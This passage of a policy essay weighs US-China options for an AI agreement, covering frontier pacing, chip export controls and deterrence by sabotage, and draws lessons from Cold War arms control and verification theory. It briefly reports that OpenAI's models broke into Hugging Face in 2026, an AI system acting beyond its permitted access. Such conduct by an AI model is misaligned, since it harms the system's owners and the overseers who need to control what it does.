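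Better monitoring does not help with such a promise, because the two countries in the example know everything and fight anyway. Monitoring does help if the treaty limits the jump itself, because inspectors can check how fast a country is building but not what it will do with its power in ten years.

Some Chinese officials seem to think about talks in these terms. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade to build toward nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, and nuclear coordination hardly caused the Soviet collapse, but the reply would fit a belief that agreements with a stronger rival precede defeat.

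### Lead first, then negotiate

Bessent's remark in May about the US lead implies that a lead makes agreement easier (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He said the lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails at all (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

This has some merit, because a country that is behind gains more from rules that slow everyone down. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a hawkish American think tank, also thinks that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, but draws the opposite conclusion. NIPP (2026) says that Beijing intends to cheat, since American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. If that is right, China's interest in a treaty is a reason to be wary of one. The argument about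 courts is strong against unverified promises but much weaker against limits that foreign inspectors can check.

The timing of the talks doesn't fit Bessent's explanation very well, because they went further between April and September, while the American lead in models shrank. But a few months of diplomacy can't settle the matter. The United States still led in chips, and the governments had a new reason to talk after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer.

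That break-in also alarmed the people who build the models. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

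The letter did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause, and Nolan explains that they wanted the option to pause. A company or country that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals, so it needs a way to check that the others are slowing too.

Nolan calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and it does leave out who would set the pace. The letter had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September, but in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks the science of verification is so young that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. That supports the letter's request for research and is a reason to doubt that a treaty will come soon.

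Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

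Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The plan protects the American lead throughout, though calling it "win first, talk later" would be unfair because Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the condition that any American slowdown be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries. If American companies slow down by more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead, run the risks the Americans were avoiding, and perhaps gain military dominance.

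Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. That is four to eight times the current lead in public models, so to gain that much time, either China would also have to slow down or the lead would have to grow.

Amodei would try to preserve the American lead while also coordinating with China. He would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on distillation and tighten security at American laboratories. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restates the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". It rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he said a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted it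 would last.

Parrack thinks Amodei is measuring the wrong lead. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. In that case, the American laboratory could give up more than two-thirds of its compute and still keep pace, and the United States could use the rest of its chips to run AI workers. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States, with nine times China's total, matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else.

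The obvious weakness is that several competing companies own those chips, not the United States as a whole. If four of them split the nine units equally, each would have a little over twice what China would have if it pooled all its chips. China has shown no sign of pooling them, but an American slowdown might give it a reason to.

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives some support to Parrack's optimism. In its model, a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead in months, because followers progress partly by copying and have less to copy as they get closer. Suppose a Chinese company's own research yields six months' worth of progress a year and copying supplies the rest. If an American company stopped with a three-month lead, the Chinese company would need somewhere between three and six months to catch up. But a leader that keeps going more slowly than the follower's own research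 will lose its lead in the same model, unless it reaches the end of the race first.

Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks any slowdown helps Beijing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed pacing that race, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Shultz objects to a company founder conducting foreign policy, and sees no evidence for the suggestion that Chinese developers don't care about losing control of AI.

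An interested party can still be right, and the second step depends on government support. Shultz's criticism matters most for the prospects of an agreement. China's foreign ministry called the September appeals for pacing "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this response partly to fierce opposition to American containment. They think Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behavior in their own models. It would have less reason to change its mind about a plan under which the United States slows development only as far as it can while staying ahead of China.

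Building a lead before negotiating seems compatible with an incident hotline, which would not reduce the lead, but it gives the follower no reason to accept a verified limit. It also faces the commitment problem, because a country that postpones the hard negotiation until it is further ahead will then need the deal less. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends raising pacing with Beijing now, by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

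### Threatening to widen the gap

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that makes it permanently second. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling", and they propose giving up throttling in exchange for pacing by both sides.

The logic is that a country compares a treaty with what it would get without one. Threatening to make the alternative worse can make the same treaty look better. Chips and rented computing power are the obvious things for Washington to throttle, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives an idea of how much that would hurt. It estimates how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese firms in 2030:

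| American policy | China's chipmaking stays weak | China's chipmaking takes off |
|---|---|---|
| Sell and rent compute to China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce tight controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Washington could offer to hold the ratio at six to one and threaten tight controls if Beijing refuses. If Chinese leaders expect their chipmakers to struggle, they should sign, because refusing would lead to a ratio of 17 to one. If they expect their chipmakers to succeed, the threat fails, because refusing would get them five to one. The outcome depends on how Beijing rates Huawei's prospects. Beijing knows more about those prospects than Washington does and has an incentive to exaggerate them.

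Holding the ratio at six to one forever would also keep China in second place, which Goldstein and Salib say it won't accept. If they are right, China needs both relief from the threat and some way to catch up, such as a ratio that shrinks each year that both sides comply. An American government that mainly fears catastrophe might accept that, but one that expects the leader to win everything would see it as helping China overtake the United States.

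Goldstein and Salib's earlier proposal, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), addressed the problem of coming second more directly. It called for both countries to jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, so that neither could race ahead alone as long as that laboratory remained the best. But the leading country would have to share the benefits of its lead from the start, and neither government has shown any interest in doing so.

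China can restrict exports too. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and it limited their export in 2025. In June 2026, Bessent threatened to retaliate against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would invite equally painful retaliation. The Rhodium Group expects concern about Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either sales or restrictions.

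### Whether chip controls are for sale

Export controls give an American negotiator something to offer that China can't easily get elsewhere. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than ten times as much electricity capacity as the United States in 2024 and trains far more scientists and engineers. He thought China lagged meaningfully in only one major ingredient of frontier AI, compute, and he called chipmaking equipment "a decisive point of strategic leverage". A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China.

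But leverage is only useful in a negotiation if its owner would give it up on some terms. Chhabra went on to say that the main question was how America could keep China behind for as long as possible. That is a coherent case for a lead, but an America with that goal would not trade any of its lead for an agreement.

Support for slowing AI development at home makes the export controls even harder to trade away. As the Rhodium Group explains, speed limits on American AI are workable only if something slows China as well, and the controls do that without China's consent. Parrack's argument that the United States is in a position to slow down also rests on the American lead in chips. So the people most worried about catastrophe, who might be expected to offer Beijing the most, have strong reasons to keep the controls, the one thing Beijing wants removed, and won't sell the chips on any terms.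 The other camp in Washington, which includes Nvidia, would sell them without waiting for a safety agreement, on the theory that this keeps China dependent.

Beijing mostly sees the controls as containment, as the *Qiushi* essay did, and has tried to reduce its reliance on American chips. In September 2025, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China's internet regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy from Nvidia. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the Trump administration then offered China chips it didn't want and got little in return.

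That is a slight overstatement. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who responded with models that need less compute. *America First Meets Safety First* concludes that controls have slowed China's progress but only delay its development of very powerful AI. If so, the controls lose bargaining value over time, and a government willing to trade them away should do so early. The table is consistent with this. Tight enforcement more than triples the American advantage, from five to 17, if Chinese chipmaking stays weak, but raises it by only two-thirds if the industry grows rapidly.

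Washington has already bargained with the controls, though not for safety:

- In August 2025, it let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump had asked for 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*.
- In October 2025, it suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its rare-earth restrictions. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls the deal a "freeze-for-freeze".
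- In January 2026, it moved chips like Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes.

The first two cases show that controls are negotiable. Beijing also learns from them that it can get relief by threatening supply chains or by letting Washington take a share of the sales. China gives up less by doing either than by accepting limits on its AI.

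The two sides left chips out of the September talks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent's proposal for an alert system did not cover export controls. Then, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centers. Trump still came home talking about joint guardrails. Tightening the controls evidently doesn't prevent modest cooperation, at least in the short run. It is much more doubtful that the two governments could agree on a verified limit while one was actively restricting the other's access to chips.

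Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* reports that the writer Sebastian Mallaby wants to scrap the chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI away from rogue actors, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mallaby thinks the controls are failing, so he believes the US would lose little by dropping them. Anyone who believes the Rhodium Group's figure of 17 to one would consider this a very large concession, particularly since China already has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

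A smaller trade would have to deal with the commitment problem, which now applies to both sides. If China slowed its AI development in return for chipmaking machines, it could speed up again after delivery and keep the machines. Finished chips are a little safer to offer, because Washington can cancel next year's shipments even if it can't recall last year's. Rented compute is the safest, since an American company can switch it off in minutes. But Beijing knows this too, and will concede least for whatever Washington can most easily take back. The most workable version is probably to rent out compute in stages, each conditional on compliance with some limit, though China would then have to rely on a supplier that changed its rules several times in about a year.

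### Deterrence by sabotage

A follower that can't get a satisfactory treaty could instead threaten to wreck the leader's project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments would do this. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the argument, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, so they will launch cyberattacks on its data centers or even bomb its chips and power supply. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

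The threat of sabotage addresses the commitment problem because the follower doesn't have to believe any promise. If the follower would destroy the leader's data centers whenever the leader tried to gain dominance, the leader can't win by racing and gives up little by agreeing to a limit. A treaty then appeals to both sides because it spares the leader an attack and the follower the need to carry one out.

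Deterrence by sabotage resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack. To deter by sabotage, the follower has to strike first, against a country that hasn't attacked anyone, based on what it thinks is happening inside the leader's AI facilities.

The follower would also need to know when to strike. The Rhodium Group describes AI that helps to build its successors as a spectrum with no single threshold, and companies are already some way along it. If the follower waits for certainty, the leader's AI may by then be able to defend its own data centers, but if it acts on suspicion, it will sometimes be wrong. If it has a 10% chance each year of mistaking ordinary work for a dash, the chance of at least one needless attack within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

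Cyberattacks are the mildest form of sabotage, but judging by Kimi K3's results in July, the follower is probably worse at them than the leader. If Chinese cyberattacks failed or did only brief damage, Beijing's only remaining option would be missile strikes, and the United States would find it very hard not to respond to those. Patell and Guest warn that a preventive war with a near-peer would be extremely damaging for the United States, and argue that this gives it a selfish reason to show restraint.

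The follower might also attack targets other than data centers. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or attack American interests before the advantage became lasting. Bauschard argues that a huge American lead, which Amodei treats as a margin of safety, could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act.

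Supporters can reply that states have sabotaged dangerous projects without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it replaced the centrifuges. A follower trying to sabotage a leader with many data centers might have to repeat the attack every few months and risk war each time.

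The threat to attack a rival's AI projects is most plausible as a reason for both sides to be cautious. It would be much less dangerous if each government knew which projects the other would attack. They would have to tell each other, which would mean negotiating a red line.

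## Arms-control agreements between rivals

Washington and Moscow spent more than forty years negotiating over weapons while preparing for war with each other. They set up a hotline, stopped some nuclear tests, capped their missile launchers and eventually let inspectors watch them destroy whole classes of missiles. Their efforts also often failed, and the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. People who cite arms control to argue for or against an AI deal with China usually consider only part of this record.

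### The atomic monopoly

In 1945 the United States became the first country to build atomic bombs, which looked like a decisive weapon. By the summer of 1946 it had about nine, while the Soviet Union had none, though Stalin had ordered a crash program within weeks of Hiroshima.

On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous step of atomic production, from the uranium mine onward, and its inspectors would have free access. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over punishing violators. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

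Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months, and controls would come afterwards. The American plan required Moscow to open its territory and stop its program while Washington still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required Washington to scrap its bombs before anyone could check what Moscow was building.

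In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Better inspections could not have fixed this commitment problem, since Moscow's doubt was about what Washington would do later. But the case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the talks may have failed for other reasons too. Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever Baruch offered, and many American officials were in no hurry to give theirs up. This was also the only atomic monopoly there has ever been, and an American lead of three months in AI models is much less than a monopoly.

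### Two agreements in the summer of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline. Both governments had already proposed better communications, but the Soviet proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest, according to the official narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021). In December 1962 Washington suggested several measures that the two sides could adopt one at a time. They signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963.

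The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a simple system that used teleprinters rather than a red telephone. A telegraph cable connected them through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, so the Soviet Union supplied the United States with four sets of Russian teleprinters. The arrangement needed no verification because both sides would notice if the line went dead.

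The United States used its hotline with the Soviet Union during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what its fleet was doing in the Mediterranean, and the two governments improved the line in 1971, 1984 and 1988. Governments have good reason to praise the hotline in their official histories. It did not limit any weapons, and nobody can say whether a war would have started without it.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty took longer to negotiate. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. Negotiators had been trying to ban all nuclear tests since 1958 but could not agree about underground ones. Other countries can detect an open-air explosion by collecting its radioactive debris, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. Washington therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but Moscow regarded them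 as spies.

By early 1963 the dispute over a nuclear test ban had narrowed to the number of on-site inspections. The Soviet Union would accept up to three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In late May, 34 American senators proposed a ban that excluded underground tests, according to an IAEA history. On July 2 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a complete ban, which the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* calls a surprise. The negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and finished in ten days.

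The two sides banned only the tests that each could detect from its own territory, and dropped the ban on underground tests, which would have required foreign inspectors. The treaty reduced fallout, a real danger to health, but testing moved underground and the arms race went on. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the ban also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

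### Counting launchers

Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbors two weeks before he flew to Moscow in May 1972 to sign two arms-control agreements. The Soviet Union, which supplied North Vietnam, received him anyway. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
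|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most launchers allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Most missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country had to scrap one older launcher for each extra one it put on a submarine. The totals therefore stayed at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358, or 38% more, for the Soviet Union.

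The United States could accept this because the agreement did not count bombers, in which it was well ahead, or warheads. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. A submarine with 16 launchers could go from 16 warheads to 160 by carrying ten on each missile instead of one, and it would still count as 16 launchers. Both countries put multiple warheads on their missiles during the 1970s, adding thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement.

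The United States and the Soviet Union counted missile launchers because satellites could see them. The text of the *Interim Agreement* (Aerospace Corporation, 2021) leaves verification to "national technical means", a state's own ways of watching a rival without its help. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. The United States wanted to ban missiles on trucks, which satellites could not easily count, but the Soviet Union refused, and the American delegation settled for a statement that it would disapprove of them. The two sides also never agreed on how to define a "heavy" missile.

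A similar freeze had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later freeze's success to better spy satellites, which let Washington drop its demand for inspections.

### Competing through a treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon signed on the same day, is more relevant to AI because it limited a technology that might have given one rival a decisive advantage, before either had made it work. A defense that could stop nearly every incoming missile would have taken away the other side's ability to retaliate. The treaty allowed each country to defend two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

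Some of the people involved in the ABM Treaty saw it as a response to a danger shared by the United States and the Soviet Union, but Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that others were trying to win. He distinguishes three reasons people want to limit weapons: to get rid of them, to create a stable balance in which nobody gains by striking first, and to gain an advantage over a rival they consider dangerous. He thinks the ABM Treaty served all three.

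Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, sought an advantage over the Soviet Union. They thought American electronics and computers would eventually produce a far better missile defense than the Soviets could build, and they wanted a dozen sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for about two sites, so they started to favor a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. When Congress later seemed willing to fund four, they asked for a treaty that gave America four sites and the Soviets one. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon gave in.

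The Pentagon got much of what it wanted from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed laboratory research and some testing, and it let either side leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. The United States used that clause to withdraw in June 2002. Thirty years is a long time for a treaty to last, but the United States had believed it would eventually win a race to build missile defenses, and it left once it felt free to pursue them.

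Unequal limits can also work if each side gets a different advantage. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of six tons of battleships for every ten allowed to the United States. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan the stronger power close to home. The limits on big ships held until the mid-1930s.

The United States and China would maneuver in the same way over an AI treaty. A cap on training compute would bind the United States first, and a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would mostly bind China, so each government would probably oppose the limit the other prefers. A treaty containing both limits would resemble the bargain of 1922. The United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in staying ahead of everyone else. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that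 they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Bessent's proposal in May to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" appeals to the same interest.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and talks about medium-range missiles in Europe collapsed. Four years later the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

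Satellites could not verify compliance with this treaty because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. Early in the decade, Washington had proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time, but Moscow refused. Coe and Vaynman recount that American officials then considered the prospect of Soviet inspectors inside plants that made stealth aircraft and radar, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal.

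The solution was to inspect much less. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other. The Americans went to Votkinsk in the Urals, where the Soviets had assembled the banned SS-20. The plant now made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar from outside, as the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains. American engineers designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted one worked. The Politburo, meanwhile, had decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments accepted the remaining risk of cheating.

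Uncertainty about Soviet intentions may even have helped arms control. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman describes American officials arguing in September 1987 about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman argues that such doubts make agreements more likely when a government has previously been sure that its rival would cheat. Suppose a treaty with good inspections is worth 10 to Washington if Moscow is sincere and −5 if Moscow cheats and gets caught. If Washington thinks sincerity is 10% likely, the treaty is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. At 50%, it is worth 2.5, so Washington should sign even though it still doubts Moscow's sincerity.

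Trump alternates between talk of winning the AI race and talk of joint guardrails, which on this view might give Beijing a reason to test whether he is serious about guardrails. Beijing has given Washington no signal as striking as Gorbachev's rise to power.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. But by then the treaty had kept a class of nuclear missiles out of Europe for about a quarter of a century.

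### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was in principle the most ambitious of these agreements, because it banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons altogether. Nixon had already given up the American program in 1969, so the convention did not require the United States to end an active one. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

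The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and within about two years it set up Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug company. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people to develop anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

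The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents based on their intended use, but the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection agreement, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheaters while learning American defense and trade secrets.

This case gives the strongest support to people who distrust arms control in general. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful agreement is impossible because the United States wants a stable world and its rivals want to upset it. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that the United States avoids acting on violations in order to protect negotiations, and keeps to treaties long after its opponents have stopped. The complaint has some force, since the United States took five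 years to leave the INF Treaty after first publicly accusing Russia of violating it. But Trachtenberg's claim is hard to reconcile with the Soviet Union's destruction of 1,846 missiles under that treaty.

The Partial Test Ban had no inspectors either, and it largely held. Other countries can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere, but a germ-weapons laboratory is hard to distinguish from a civilian one. Violations of a red line on AI would also be easy to detect if it banned, for example, an attack that the victim could recognize and trace. A broken promise not to train a model that can design pathogens would be hard to detect, as germ-weapons work is.

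### Why there are so few treaties

Vaynman counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, less than one a year worldwide. The usual explanation for their rarity is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a country that wants to prove its honesty can always let inspectors in. They think countries hold back because inspectors might see more than is safe to reveal.

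A simplified version of their model shows when a country would do better to comply. Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to a country that might cheat. A secret program would cost it 5 a year and have a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon worth 300, so a year of cheating gains it 0.1 × 300 − 5 = 25 on average, before counting the possible loss of the treaty. The treaty ends if the program produces the weapon or the other side discovers the program. If *d* is the yearly chance of discovery, the average loss from cheating is (0.1 + 0.9*d*) × 100, and complying is better when *d* is above about 17%.

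If the weapon is worth 700 instead, *d* has to be above 61%. If it is still worth 300 but the program has a 30% chance of success each year, *d* has to be above 79%. So a government that thinks AI is both decisive and close will demand far more intrusive monitoring than one that thinks it is neither.

Monitoring can also reveal too much. Inspections that expose a country's weak points make that country easier to attack, and past some level of openness the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the treaty. A deal is possible only if cheating can be deterred with less monitoring than the inspected country can safely allow.

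Iraq in the 1990s was above that limit. Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programs by 1996, but the office that had hidden them also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Full inspections would have helped the Americans overthrow him, so he obstructed them. Washington took this as proof that he had weapons, and it invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because its military stores were nearly empty and it didn't want France to find out.

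The model implies that if inspectors could detect cheating without learning anything else, some deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon. A cheater would be caught at once and the other side would respond as it would have without a treaty, so signing would leave that side no worse off. Belief in a decisive prize would then impede a treaty mostly by raising the amount of monitoring needed. This assumes that a country that has held back can restart immediately, which is optimistic if it has disbanded its research teams.

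Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, theorize that the difficulty of limiting a weapon by agreement depends on how easily an outsider can tell the military version of the technology from the civilian one, and on how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look closely if the two versions are similar, and if the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals a great deal about a country's other military and commercial activities.

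| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, tanks: agreements that rely on spying or narrow inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone". In the late 1970s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban weapons that destroy satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The United States refused and could not prove that the shuttle was harmless. The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement they found in the dead zone, and its history does little to weaken their argument.

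Nuclear reactors are just as ambiguous, because the same plants can make fuel or bomb material. But an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting a reactor. That helps explain why so many countries accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, so Moscow would have less reason to attack.

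Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for making SALT I possible, while another account credits the move of Soviet missiles into silos. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and military missiles from similar pads with the same boosters. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, so nobody could confuse them with spacecraft launchers. Satellites improved over the same years, so the history doesn't clearly show which change mattered more. If better satellites made SALT I possible, AI negotiators should wait for better ways to monitor chips. If the silos did, the US and China could start by keeping the AI projects they most want to limit in separate buildings.

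### The talks that left no treaty

Listing famous treaties can overstate how well arms control works. Governments signed those treaties because they could verify compliance or because they didn't much want what they were giving up, and both reasons also make a treaty easier to keep. The record of the INF Treaty is therefore weak evidence of how well a treaty on submarines would have worked. Proposals that were never negotiated are largely missing even from lists of failures.

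Counting treaties can also understate how often restraint succeeds because, as Vaynman points out, states that already trust each other often hold back without a written agreement.

Coe and Vaynman include failures, and the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Vaynman and Volpe try to cover every major weapon technology of the modern era, 24 in all, which is a much better sample than a list of famous treaties. But they leave out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, which they say states had little to gain from limiting. AI is arguably more like electricity than like a missile, so their forecast that AI will fall in the dead zone extrapolates beyond the cases they studied. The forecast is probably still right about military AI in general, but two governments that feared losing control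 of superintelligence would have much more to gain from a limit than anyone ever had from limiting electricity.

### What carries over to AI

The hotline is the Cold War agreement that applies best to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it within months of nearly going to war, since it required neither to give up a weapon, and the same reasoning applies to an AI incident channel. The Cold War also offers a precedent for testing agreements. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists set up instruments at each other's nuclear test sites and measured one explosion at each. This helped settle a measurement dispute that had held up a 1974 treaty, which both countries ratified in 1990.

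The comparison with arms control is mixed for verified limits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item on the international list of nuclear dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In this respect, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment.

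The use of data centers is harder to control than uranium enrichment. Enriching uranium to bomb grade takes time and leaves traces, but a data center can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model in the time it takes to load the software. The same building may hold the company's trade secrets, its customers' data and some military work, and an inspector who saw enough to rule out a banned project might see all of that too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think monitoring devices could eventually confirm compliance without revealing such secrets, though few of these devices exist yet.

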